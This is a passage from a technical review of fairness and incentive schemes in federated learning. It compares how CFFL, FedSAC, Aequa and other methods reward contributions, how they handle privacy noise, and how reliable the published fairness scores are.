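The figures for federated averaging are odd, since a shared model can't have an average accuracy of 53% and a best of 93% on the same test. The likely reason, given in *FedSAC* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), is that the earlier work let each party train for one more epoch on its own data at the end. If a party had images of only one digit, its model would quickly get worse at recognizing the others, so the reported average would be much lower than the shared model's accuracy.

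Two later groups also found the opposite for accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with ten parties holding different amounts of data, the best party reached 34.60% under the cosine scheme, 41.23% when training alone and 48.36% with federated averaging. In *Aequa*, Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025) measured 61.29% for the cosine scheme and 89.99% for federated averaging when the parties had equal shares of CIFAR-10. Both groups were promoting competing schemes and used different networks, but losses this large make the original result doubtful.

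The scheme's speed is a clearer advantage. With ten parties on MNIST, grading took about 5 seconds, compared with almost 12,000 seconds for a Shapley method based on validation accuracy.

### Updates from fewer parties

In *Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Kong, Li and Zhou (2022) also proposed a reward scheme to encourage parties to contribute as much data as they can. Their server ranks the parties' models on a validation set to decide how to combine them. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024) objected that a server may not have a validation set, and that neither this scheme nor the cosine scheme came with a proof that training converges.

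In Wu and colleagues' own scheme, each party receives complete updates, but from only some of the others. The server draws these parties at random and averages their updates with the party's own. The fraction it draws is:

γ_i = min{(p_i / p_ceil)^(1 − κ), 1}

Here p_i is the party's contribution, measured however the parties choose, and p_ceil is a fixed ceiling. The sharing coefficient κ ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values make rewards more equal. In a group of 50, a party that contributes a quarter of the ceiling receives updates from 13 of the other 49 parties if κ is 0, from 25 if κ is 0.5, and from 38 if κ is 0.8.

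CFFL and the cosine scheme compare each party with the best contributor, so if all parties contribute equally little, they all get the top reward. Wu and colleagues prove that parties could settle into this state. The fixed ceiling is meant to prevent this by giving low contributions low rewards whatever the other parties do, although a party above the ceiling has no reason to contribute more.

The parties' models drift apart because each party adds different updates to its own model. A strong party then receives updates that others computed on worse models, which Wu and colleagues call error propagation. If even one party contributes less than the maximum, their upper bound on every party's loss, including the best contributor's, no longer shrinks to the optimum with more training.

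Their remedy is to send each party a complete reference model with a small probability q in every round. They prove that every party's model then eventually reaches the optimum, provided that contributions do not shrink too fast. The proof assumes smooth and strongly convex losses but does not need L ≤ μ. Because every model reaches the optimum, the differences in model quality disappear in the long run. Wu and colleagues reply that training always stops at some point, and that until then a higher contributor has a better guarantee. But this guarantee is an upper limit on the loss, so the higher contributor's model may not actually be better.

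They trained 50 parties with different amounts of data for 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Without the reference model, a party that contributed very little reached only 4.6% accuracy with κ = 0 and 19.2% with κ = 0.8. With κ = 0.5, raising q from 0 to 0.01 improved accuracy but lowered the fairness score from 0.88 to 0.61.

Tastan and colleagues make three criticisms of this method:

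- The reference model gives free-riders a complete model from time to time.
- Parties start each round from different models, which can make training unstable.
- A weak party may happen to draw updates from the best contributors, so fewer updates do not necessarily mean a worse model.

The first criticism is the most serious. Wu and colleagues observe that a free-rider's model improves when the free-rider receives the reference model, then gets worse again as poor updates arrive. But the free-rider can save a copy of the good model. With q = 0.01, it has a 95% chance of receiving at least one reference model in the last 300 of 1,000 training rounds.

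Tastan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 give the second criticism some support. When the data were evenly divided, Wu and colleagues' method reached 88.42% accuracy, close to the 89.99% for federated averaging. When the parties had very different mixtures of classes, it reached only 46.36%, against 74.73% for federated averaging.

The third is plausible for IID data, where averaging 13 updates instead of 50 mainly adds noise. But drawing fewer updates can still be a severe penalty, as the 4.6% accuracy shows.

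### Parts of the network

Wang and colleagues' FedSAC avoids some of this drift by giving every party a submodel taken from the same network. The server measures the importance of each neuron, a unit of the network with its own parameters, by setting those parameters to zero and recording how much the loss on a validation set increases. It scales the results to add up to 100 and repeats the measurement every ten epochs.

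A party's contribution c is its standalone accuracy, and its reputation is e^(βc), scaled so that the highest is 100. The server builds the party's submodel by adding neurons, starting with the least important, until their total importance reaches the party's reputation. A weak party therefore gets many unimportant neurons but not the few most important ones.

For example, suppose three parties have standalone accuracies of 80%, 75% and 60%. With β = 10, one of the values that Wang and colleagues tried, their reputations are 100, 61 and 14. If a network had five neurons with importances of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40, the first party would receive all five, the second four, and the third one. When the server combines the trained submodels, it averages each parameter over only the parties that had it, so neurons that few parties trained still count fully.

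The fairness score can be high even when rewards barely differ. In an example from Wang and colleagues, contributions of 1, 9 and 11 with rewards of 99, 99.2 and 99.3 score 0.99. They therefore add a stricter condition, bounded collaborative fairness, which requires each party's final accuracy to be above its standalone accuracy but less than halfway from there to the best final accuracy. No scheme can meet this condition if it is taken literally, because the party with the best model would have to be less than halfway to its own accuracy. The upper limit makes sense only for the other parties.

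FedSAC's best party was more accurate than the best party under federated averaging in all 15 of Wang and colleagues' settings, which combined three image collections with five ways of dividing the data. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points. However, Wang and colleagues used a simple network with two hidden layers that reached only about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% in Tastan and colleagues' tests. Measuring the importance of neurons also takes more computation as networks grow, because the server has to test each one.

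The fairness proof has the same weakness as before, because it requires L ≤ μ. The convergence proof assumes that the server assigns every neuron equally often in the long run, but the scheme deliberately withholds important neurons from weak parties. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* objects that the server has to know all standalone accuracies in advance, which may be unrealistic. If parties report these themselves, a weak party could get a better submodel by exaggerating.

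### One network at several widths

Aequa (Tastan et al., ICML 2025) trains one network that works at several widths. The quarter-width version uses a quarter of the network, and the wider versions contain it. At each training step, a party updates the full network and a version of random width, so that accuracy falls gradually as the network gets narrower. After training, the server gives each party a version whose accuracy suits its contribution.

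To choose these accuracies, the server minimises:

f(a) = −(average gain) / (variance of gain + ε)

Gain is final accuracy minus contribution, which is usually measured as standalone accuracy, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scheme requires individual rationality, meaning that no party may have a negative gain. The server searches for the best allocation by simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time.

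Tastan and colleagues prove that the best contributor always receives the full model. If the server can produce any accuracy it wants, all parties also gain the same amount. With standalone accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and a full model that reaches 90%, for example, the final accuracies are 70%, 80% and 90%. (Strictly, the optimum gives the weaker parties slightly more because ε is not zero, but the difference is negligible.)

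Aequa therefore gives every party the same gain rather than a gain proportional to its contribution. The weakest party gets a 70% model, although the server has a 90% one.

The narrowest version sets a minimum accuracy, which may be too high in practice because a very weak party can then gain more than the others. When a few parties held most of the data, Wu and colleagues' method sometimes kept gains more equal than Aequa did. Tastan and colleagues improved Aequa's results by reducing the minimum width from a quarter to a tenth, which made the worst available model less accurate.

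The full model roughly matched or beat federated averaging. It came first or tied in 17 of 24 settings, and its accuracy ranged from 1.0 percentage point below federated averaging to 2.4 above. On CIFAR-10 with equal data, it reached 90.84%, against 89.99% for federated averaging. Tastan and colleagues also tested Aequa on handwriting from 3,597 people, treating each person as a party. Accuracy was 73.10%, against 71.48% for federated averaging with extra local training. The standard deviation of the gains fell from 5.07 to 2.57 points, and the average gain rose from 47.02 to 52.19. Each round took 31% longer.

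The main weakness is that the server sends the full network to every party in every round, so a weak party could keep it and ignore the narrower version it receives at the end. Tastan and colleagues therefore assume that every party trains inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. All parties need this hardware and have to trust its manufacturer.

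According to the paper's conclusion, trusted hardware is not strictly necessary. In an alternative version, the server grades parties during training, for example by the cosine gradient Shapley value, and sends each one only the network width it has earned, so weak parties do not receive the full network. But the width then depends directly on the party's score, so the results about equal gains no longer apply, and any error in the score produces a wrong reward. In tests on CIFAR-10, this version did somewhat worse than the original but better than the older schemes.

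### How the schemes compare

The table compares the schemes on three points. The accuracy column compares the best party's model, or the full model in Aequa, with federated averaging.

| Scheme | Accuracy of the best model | How a weak party could escape its grade | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFFL | 3.0 points lower with 20 parties on MNIST | Overstate its data | No fairness theorem |
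| RFFL | Higher in its own tests | Return earlier updates | No fairness theorem |
| Cosine gradient Shapley value | Higher in its own tests, much lower in later ones | Return earlier updates | Order of losses, if the loss is a round bowl |
| Wu and colleagues | Lower in Tastan and colleagues' tests | Save a reference model | All parties reach the optimum eventually, for strongly convex losses |
| FedSAC | 0.1 to 2.3 points higher in its own tests | Exaggerate its standalone accuracy | Order of losses, if the loss is a round bowl |
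| Aequa | 1.0 point lower to 2.4 higher in its own tests | Keep the full network, without trusted hardware | Equal gains, if any accuracy is available |

Aequa gives the server the most direct control over accuracy, because the server can measure each version of the model before handing it out. The earlier schemes control only what a party receives during training, and the effect of this on the final model is hard to predict. But Aequa's guarantee covers only how contribution scores are turned into rewards, so a hospital with rare cases will still get a poor model if its score is low.

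All six schemes also depend on a server that follows the rules. A bank that runs the server could take the full model regardless of how much it contributed.

### Influence instead of a better model

Two papers from February 2026 use a party's weight in the shared model as its reward. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) bases this weight partly on how well a party's internal representations of its data match those of the shared model. It also gives more weight to parties that have taken part less often recently, to offset their absence from earlier rounds.

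*WinFLoRA* (2026) applies a weight-based reward to large language models. Parties adapt a common model to their task by training additional parameters, less than 5% of the total, and add different amounts of noise to protect their data.

If a server rewards parties by giving them more weight in a single shared model, it has no better model to keep from weak parties. When the parties' data differ, a higher weight pulls the shared model towards a party's own data, which can make it more useful to that party. But if two banks have similar customers, the model serves both equally well, and the larger bank gains no advantage over its rival from its higher weight.

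## What happens to fairness when parties want more privacy?

Rewarding contributions with more accurate models conflicts with privacy in two ways. A party that protects its data by sharing less or adding noise also contributes less, so it receives a worse model. Encryption avoids the noise, but it hides each party's update, and a server needs that update to measure the party's contribution.

### Noise and sharing levels in FDPDDL

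The successor to FPPDL, which Lyu and colleagues called FDPDDL (Fair and Differentially Private Decentralised Deep Learning), keeps the points and the opening labelling test but protects gradients with noise instead of encryption. Noise enters at two stages:

- **Before trading**, each party adds noise while training the generator of its artificial samples, with a privacy limit of ε = 4.
- **During trading**, each party adds noise while computing its gradients, with a limit of ε = 2. It first shortens any single example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, so that no record has a large effect. It stops training when it reaches the limit.

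The limits add up to ε = 6 for each party. This is a weak guarantee, because one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 400. The real protection is probably even weaker, because the parties expanded their data 100-fold, as in FPPDL. For census and hospital records, they did this by copying each record 100 times.

Parties set how much privacy they want through their sharing level. A party that wants more privacy releases fewer samples and gradient entries, so it has fewer points to spend on other parties' gradients. But a lower sharing level does not strengthen the formal privacy guarantee, because the gradient already contains the noise when the party selects entries from it. Parties that share 10% and 50% both have ε = 6, but the party that shares 10% can get fewer gradients from others.

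Withholding entries may still help against attacks that reconstruct data from gradients, but even a party with a sharing level of 0.5 withholds far more than was needed to stop the attack in Zhu and colleagues' test.

Buyers also grade each seller by comparing their validation accuracy with the seller's gradients (a) and without them (b):

credibility = 1 / (1 + e^(−15(x − 0.5))), where x = a / (a + b)

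This formula barely separates good sellers from bad ones. A seller that raises a buyer's accuracy from 78% to 80% gets 0.52, one that changes nothing gets 0.50, and one that lowers it from 82% to 80% gets 0.48. The sharing level therefore influences what a party receives much more than this score does.

When sharing levels varied between 0.1 and 0.5, the fairness score was between 0.85 and 0.97 with 4 parties and between 0.65 and 0.78 with 50. Parties that revealed more tended to get better models. The table compares accuracies in per cent, with ranges across the three settings that Lyu and colleagues also used for FPPDL. The distributed scheme ran without noise.

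| Data and network | Parties | Standalone | FDPDDL | FPPDL | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 4 | 93.81 | 94.34–94.62 | 95.23–95.93 | 96.25 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50 | 94.05 | 97.47–98.05 | 98.07–98.22 | 98.83 |
| SVHN, simple | 4 | 57.85 | 67.74–68.57 | 73.74–74.57 | 78.34 |
| SVHN, simple | 50 | 59.18 | 83.34–84.51 | 86.34–86.57 | 89.21 |
| Hospital records, simple | 4 | 53.51 | 63.21–63.38 | – | 65.58 |
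| Hospital records, simple | 50 | 53.95 | 74.55–74.62 | – | 77.12 |

The gap between FDPDDL and FPPDL shows roughly how much noise lowers accuracy, although the two schemes also grade sellers differently. The gap is about six points for four parties on SVHN and less than one point for 50 parties on MNIST. On the hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission within 30 days, a party training alone on 400 patients did little better than guessing, so even noisy collaboration helped a lot.

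These figures are again maximum accuracies, so they don't show what the most private party received. All parties also had the same ε, so the experiments don't test what happens when one party wants more noise than the others.

### Rewards when parties choose their own noise

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, let each party choose its own ε and reduce its reward if it adds more noise. Their scheme has four steps:

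1. Each party computes a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains everything the model needs from the data. To estimate an average, for example, a sum and a count are enough.
2. It adds noise whose variance is proportional to 1/ε, and sends the noisy summary to a mediator along with the number of records and the noise level.
3. The mediator computes the value of every group of parties, and from these values each party's Shapley value φ.
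4. It gives each party a model whose value depends on φ.

The value of a group is its Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the group's summaries move the model from its starting probabilities:

v(C) = KL(p(θ | o_C) ‖ p(θ))

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, o_C the group's noisy summaries, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Noisier summaries are weaker evidence, so they change the model less. Sim and colleagues prove that if a party adds more noise, the expected value of every group that includes that party falls.

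The target value of party i's model is:

r_i = v(N) × (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ

N is the full group of parties, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how steeply rewards fall. A party with a quarter of the highest Shapley value gets a model worth 25% of the best one if ρ is 1, 50% if ρ is 0.5, and 76% if ρ is 0.2. To produce a weaker model, the mediator reduces the weight of all the evidence by the same factor, as if the parties had supplied fewer records. In the tests, this gave better predictions than weakening the model with extra noise.

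Sim and colleagues tested the scheme with three parties on synthetic data, Californian house prices and the records of 614 people tested for diabetes. They varied the second party's ε from 0.004 to 12.5, fixed the others' at 0.2 and set ρ to 0.2. As the second party reduced its noise, its model improved and it went from the least to the most valuable party, although the third party always had more data.

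The mediator must account for the noise when it interprets the summaries. When it treated noisy summaries as exact, the second party's value fell on the two real datasets as that party gave up privacy. The party had the highest value and received nearly the best model when it was most private, because the noise made its data look surprising.

The scheme aims to give each party a better model than it could train alone on its own noisy summary. A hospital willing to use its exact records internally has a better alternative, and Sim and colleagues acknowledge that it could lose by joining. That loss could be substantial, since at ε = 1 noise reduced the value of the parties' combined data by 26% for diabetes, 37% for house prices and 41% for the synthetic data.

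The scheme also relies on parties reporting honestly. It covers only Bayesian models with a suitable summary, and only a single round of sharing, so it doesn't yet apply to neural networks trained over many rounds.

### Scoring parties under secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, a server can't compare the parties' updates or test different groups of parties. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) proposed two scores that parties can help compute without revealing their updates.

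Let M₀ be the shared model before a round, M the shared model after it, and U_i party i's share of the change. Everyone knows M₀ and M. Party i can also construct M₀ + U_i, which contains only its own update, and M − U_i, which contains all the others. It tests these models on a test set that all parties hold and reports the results.

The score called Fair-Private starts from:

α_i = ½[v(M) − v(M − U_i)] + ½[v(M₀ + U_i) − v(M₀)]

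Each party's score is the average of what it adds to the group of all the others and what it adds to an empty group. The server then scales the scores to add up to v(M). For the three clinics from the earlier example, the scaled scores are 27.0, 26.1 and 27.0, almost the same as their Shapley values of 27, 26 and 27. With more parties, the score leaves out many more combinations.

Under Fair-Private, a party reports the results that determine its own score, so it can easily exaggerate. The alternative, Everybody-Else, starts from what the other parties report:

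e_i = Σ_{j≠i} [v(M) − v(M₀ + U_j) + v(M − U_j) − v(M₀)]

Each term is large if party j contributes little, so party i scores highly if the others report small contributions. The server again scales the scores so that they add up to v(M). The table shows which properties each score has.

| Property | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to the full value | No | Yes | Yes |
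| A party that adds nothing gets zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal contributors get equal scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores start from other parties' reports | No | No | Yes |

Neither new score satisfies additivity, the fourth condition behind the Shapley value. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues state that no score under secure aggregation can be additive and also always add up to the full value.

Everybody-Else loses more fairness than the table suggests. In the paper's own example, three parties have Shapley values of 0, 1 and 2. Fair-Private reproduces these exactly, but Everybody-Else gives 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Rearranging the formula shows that e_i is twice α_i plus a constant that is the same for every party. If everyone is honest, the two scores therefore rank the parties identically, but the constant shrinks the gaps between them. With nine parties whose α values add up to the full value,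 the gaps are 64 times smaller, and a free-rider that adds nothing gets 98% of an equal share.

The protection against manipulation is also incomplete. The proof shows that a party's reports don't appear in its own sum, but they still affect the total the server uses for scaling. Suppose the party with a Shapley value of 0 claims that its update alone is worth 3 and that the others' updates are worth nothing without it. The Everybody-Else scores change from 0.75, 1 and 1.25 to 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives the free-rider the highest score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues recognise that a party can lower its rivals' scores by misreporting, and suggest replacing the sum with a median or checking for unusual reports.

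With honest parties, both scores work well. The researchers trained image classifiers with nine parties and compared each score's ranking with the ranking by Shapley values from models retrained for every group:

| Images | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue samples | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
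| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The two new scores should produce the same ranking, so the small differences between them must come from something other than the formulas, such as separate training runs. With 15 parties, the scores' correlations with a Shapley approximation that needs less computation were still between 0.84 and 0.87, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for leave-one-out.

The scores are hard to combine with model rewards, because every party needs the full shared model M to test M − U_i, and a graded scheme would withhold M from weak contributors. Trusted hardware, as in Aequa, might solve this by letting a party test a model it can't copy. Without such hardware, the scores are better suited to dividing money or weighting updates. Every party also needs the test set, so it can't be kept hidden to discourage parties from tailoring their data to it.

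### Unequal privacy risk

Parties that follow the same protocol can face very different privacy risks. Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki (2025), in *FinP*, studied source inference, an attack in which a server that knows a record was in the training data tries to find out which party supplied it. The server runs the record through each party's model and picks the party whose model has the lowest error. Parties with unusual data are more exposed because their models tend to memorise it. For example, a person with a disability may move in a way that is easy to recognise in data from a phone's motion sensors.

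In a test with motion data from 30 people, the attack identified the right person 19.3% of the time on average, compared with 3.3% by chance. The success rates for the most and least exposed people differed by 48 percentage points. Adding noise at ε = 32 reduced the model's accuracy from 77.0% to 42.3% but lowered the attack's average success rate only to 16.6%. The remaining risk was also spread less evenly across people.

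In Zhao and colleagues' handwriting data with ten writers, the mildest noise they tried narrowed the gap in privacy risk between the most and least exposed from 40 points to 26, but reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 50.0%. These data don't fully support their conclusion that noise makes privacy risk less equal. *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (2025) also found that more noise lowers accuracy and narrows differences in privacy loss between devices with different hardware.

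FinP estimates a party's risk from how sharply the error curves around its model, which is a sign of overfitting. Parties with a high risk rank train with a stronger penalty against memorising, and the server gives their updates less weight, in proportion to 1 minus the rank. Three parties with ranks of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get weights of 7%, 33% and 60%, and a party with a rank of 1 gets no weight. Since the rank measures how much a party's curvature differs from the others', a party with an unusually flat curve can also lose weight, even though flatness suggests less memorising.

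On CIFAR-10 with ten parties, FinP reduced the average attack success rate from 30.9% to 10.1%, almost exactly the rate expected by chance, and accuracy rose slightly. On the motion data, it barely changed the average success rate and left the 48-point gap unchanged.

On the server side, FinP protects an exposed party by reducing its weight in the shared model, which also makes the model less suited to that party's data. This protection conflicts with schemes such as CoRe-Fed and WinFLoRA, which use weight in the shared model as a reward.

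### A fair price or a penalty?

Giving a worse model to a party that wants more privacy can be considered fair because its privacy harms the others. According to *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025), the classic private version of federated averaging has to apply the strictest party's privacy level to everyone, which adds unnecessary noise and lowers accuracy for all. Letting parties choose their own levels avoids this, but if the reward is the same whatever they choose, they have little reason to accept less privacy. Sim and colleagues argue that parties may then ask for more privacy than they need, out of excessive caution, mistrust or convenience. A lower reward for more privacy makes them consider how much they need.

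A less accurate model can be seen as a penalty for needing privacy, because parties often don't choose how much they need. A psychiatric clinic may need more noise than an eye clinic because its records could do more harm if they leaked. If both have equally useful data, the psychiatric clinic gets a worse model, and its patients get worse predictions because their condition is sensitive. In *The Fair Value of Data Under Heterogeneous Privacy Constraints in Federated Learning*, Kang, Pedarsani and Ramchandran (2023) similarly note that people with a disease may be more reluctant to share data about it, which would bias the data a platform collects. They add that higher payments could offset this if such data are especially valuable, but leave the question to future work.

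How the server chooses parties could worsen this bias. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) reports up to 10% better accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the server considers privacy levels in its choice. But if the server mostly avoids parties that add more noise, the model will learn less from people with sensitive records.

Training can also be designed so that privacy reduces a party's contribution less. *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025) lets parties add more noise in early rounds, when the model learns coarse patterns, and less in later rounds, when it learns fine details. A party that wants more privacy can then contribute more under the same overall guarantee, so its seemingly low contribution is partly a result of how training is designed.

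Sim and colleagues recognise two ethical problems with their scheme. Parties might give up too much privacy to get a better model, so they suggest that the mediator require a minimum level of noise. A party that needs strong privacy might also be denied the best model, so they suggest a smaller ρ, which brings every party's reward closer to the best model. The minimum noise level doesn't help a party that needs more privacy than the others.

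The argument for giving a weaker model to a party that adds more noise is convincing only if that party can choose to add less. The noise has already made the shared model worse for everyone, and weakening one party's copy does not improve the others'. It can only encourage that party to add less noise next time. If the law or the nature of the records determines how much noise a hospital must add, a weaker model can't change that amount and only gives the hospital's patients worse predictions.

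## Do high fairness scores show that models are fairly graded?

Most of the evidence that graded schemes treat parties fairly consists of fairness scores close to 1. Such a score is informative only if ungraded schemes score clearly lower and the grading causes the difference. Published results give reason to doubt both conditions.

### Scores for schemes that don't grade

Federated averaging ignores contribution when it hands out models, so researchers use it as a baseline. In the paper that introduced CFFL, Lyu and colleagues report fairness scores of 0.03, −0.50 and 0.60 for federated averaging on MNIST with 5, 10 and 20 parties. The parties' models were nearly identical and differed only because the parties took turns. Lyu and colleagues expected a scheme with no fairness mechanism to score low, but it should score near zero every time, and these scores range from −0.50 to 0.60.

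In 2021, Xu and colleagues also tested federated averaging on MNIST, with the same total number of images and the same kind of uneven division, but with a different network. The signs reversed:

| Parties | Score in the CFFL paper | Score in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.50 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.60 | −0.33 |

When ten parties had equal amounts of similar data, federated averaging had a fairness score of −0.46. Since no party contributed noticeably more than another, this score can't show that the scheme treated anyone unfairly.

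The scores vary so much because the formula divides by the spread of the final accuracies, even when that spread is very small. For three parties with standalone accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, final accuracies of 90.1%, 90.0% and 90.2% give a score of 0.5, while 90.2%, 90.0% and 90.1% give −0.5. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the only difference is that the first party's model gets ten more right and the third party's gets ten fewer.

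Graded schemes can have the same problem. Xu and colleagues tested their cosine scheme with five parties that held different amounts of MNIST data. The fairness score was 0.996 when the altruism parameter β was 1.5 and −0.34 when β was 2. In both cases, the average accuracy was 96% and the best was 97%, to the nearest percentage point.

### How high a score has to be

A small group can easily produce a high correlation by chance. The usual test converts the score r of n parties into the statistic

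t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and calls the result significant if unrelated quantities would produce a value at least this far from zero less than 5% of the time. The test assumes that the values roughly follow a bell curve. The score must then exceed these thresholds:

| Parties | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant score | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

In the first version of the FPPDL paper, fairness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 with 4 parties and from 0.57 to 0.75 with 50. Most of the 4-party range is below the threshold for that number of parties, while the entire 50-party range is far above its threshold. The lower scores with 50 parties are therefore better evidence that contribution and accuracy were related.

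None of the six scores that Xu and colleagues report for federated averaging on MNIST with 10 or 20 parties reaches its threshold, so chance could explain them all. Chance is a less convincing explanation for some of the baseline scores in the CFFL paper. With 20 parties, selective sharing scored −0.82 when parties uploaded a tenth of their gradients and 0.80 when they uploaded all of them. The order in which parties took turns may have contributed to these scores. Lyu and colleagues numbered the parties from the least data to the most. If the parties also took turns in that order, those with more data always went later, and the score can't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of going later.

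A significant score is also weak evidence of grading. In the CFFL paper, selective sharing scored 0.91 with five parties, which is significant even though the scheme doesn't grade anyone. In a large group, even a weak relationship is significant. With 3,597 writers, Tastan and colleagues measured 0.29 for federated averaging followed by one epoch of local training. That exceeds the threshold of about 0.03 for a group of that size, although the server had sent every writer the same model.

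### What happens when researchers repeat the tests

The significance test accounts for chance differences between parties in one run, but training is also partly random, so the score can change from run to run. Wang and colleagues ran each of their tests five times with ten parties. When the parties held different amounts of data, federated averaging scored an average of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, −0.19 on SVHN and −0.20 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The scores varied by about 0.25 between runs on each dataset, so a single run could easily have had the opposite sign.

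Tastan and colleagues also repeated their tests five times and included the cosine scheme. The table compares their results with the original ones for β = 1. The two studies used different networks and different uneven divisions of the data. Xu and colleagues used a power law, while Tastan and colleagues gave six parties 15% of the data each and divided the rest among the others.

| Images and division | Original score | Score in the later tests |
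|---|---|---|
| MNIST, equal data | 0.94 | −0.30 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, equal data | 0.99 | 0.05 ± 0.42 |
| MNIST, different amounts | 0.96 | 0.34 ± 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, different amounts | 0.99 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |

Only the last result held up. For MNIST with different amounts of data, the scores varied so much that at least one of the five runs must have scored above 0.7 and at least one below −0.4. Someone who ran the experiment only once could have reported a score in either range.

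The high original scores for equal data were not good evidence of fairness, because they mostly reflect accidental differences between nearly equal parties. Aequa consistently scores between 0.96 and 0.99 on equal data because its server chooses each party's model using the same standalone accuracies that later form the score's horizontal axis. This does little harm, since Aequa is designed to give parties equal gains and so doesn't widen the small gaps between them. But the score shows only that the server assigned models as planned, not that it measured contribution correctly. Wang and colleagues went further and had every scheme in their comparison distribute rewards by standalone accuracy instead of its own estimate of contribution. Their scores therefore don't test those estimates, which Pejo and colleagues found to be unstable.

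### Which part of a scheme produces the score?

A graded scheme has a method for measuring contribution, a rule for what each party receives, and a rule for how the party updates its model. In *Re-examining Contribution Fairness in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, Costa Campos (2026) investigated which of these is responsible for the high scores.

Costa Campos implemented two schemes, CFFL and the approximate version of the cosine scheme, and compared them on four benchmark datasets with several ways of dividing the training data. The thesis then reports ablations, experiments that change one component at a time. These varied the gradient from which the server makes the rewards, the sparsification of that gradient, and whether parties keep their own local gradients.

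Keeping local gradients had a large effect. In CFFL, a party adds its own full update to its model along with whatever the server sends, minus a correction so that its own update doesn't count twice. If the server sent nothing, every party would train alone and the fairness score would be exactly 1. Local gradients push the score toward 1 even when the server does send something, because a party with better data also computes better updates for itself.

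Costa Campos found that this detail, which papers usually treat as secondary, causes much of the difference between the final models. It also strongly helps preserve the parties' ranking, which contributes to the high published scores. The server's contribution estimates do not affect this detail.

Results from other papers fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report scores of 0.97 and 0.99 for federated averaging when ten parties held different amounts of data or different numbers of classes. Their own scheme scored 0.99 and 1.00, so grading could add very little.

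Wang and colleagues gave each party under federated averaging one extra epoch of training on its own data at the end. When the parties held different numbers of classes, that epoch was enough for a fairness score of 0.85 on CIFAR-10. CFFL scored 0.90, the cosine scheme 0.91, and q-FFL 0.99, even though q-FFL aims for equal performance.

The FedSAC paper also tests the method without the module that assigns submodels by contribution. The fairness score was still above 0.9 in five of the six settings where the parties held different amounts of data or different numbers of classes.

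Local training can also lower the score. When six parties held most of the data, Tastan and colleagues measured scores of −0.63 on MNIST and −0.76 on SVHN for federated averaging with a final local epoch. A party with more data takes more training steps in an epoch, so its model may move further from the shared one and lose some accuracy. This would make the scores consistently negative even though the server treated all parties alike.

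### How much sparsification separates the models

In the thesis, sparsification produced clear differences between the parties' models mainly when the server removed at least 70% of a gradient's entries. Below that level, the parties tended to end up with nearly identical models. Engineers originally developed this kind of sparsification to shorten messages without disturbing training, so it is plausible that removing fewer entries would do little to lower a model's accuracy.

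With β = 1, the cosine scheme reaches the threshold of removing 70% of the entries only if a party's score is about 30% of the highest score or less. If the server measures a party's contribution as half that of the best party, that party loses about half of the entries and might still get almost the same model. When Xu and colleagues randomised labels, only the party with 60% of its labels randomised lost more than 70% of the entries on average.

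The exact threshold may differ for other networks and tasks. The more general problem is that accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the server removes gradient entries, so the server can't use sparsification to turn small differences in contribution into correspondingly small differences in accuracy. This criticism applies to CFFL, the cosine scheme and others that send parties part of a gradient, but not to Aequa, whose server controls accuracy directly.

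### Kendall's tau and the Gini mean difference

Costa Campos also found that the fairness score can stay high even when most parties end up with nearly identical models and the final accuracies no longer follow the order of the standalone accuracies. The thesis proposes two measures to detect this.

Kendall's tau measures whether the order survives. It considers every pair of parties and checks whether the one with the higher standalone accuracy also has the higher final accuracy. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order, then, without ties:

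τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The result is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

The Gini mean difference is the average difference in the final models' accuracy over all pairs of parties, in percentage points.

Suppose five parties have standalone accuracies of 50%, 80%, 82%, 84% and 86%. The table shows four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Final accuracies | Fairness score | Kendall's tau | Gini mean difference | Average gain | Smallest gain |
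|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models, order mostly lost | 88.0, 90.3, 90.2, 90.1, 90.0 | 0.96 | −0.2 | 0.96 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| Similar models, order kept | 90.0, 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
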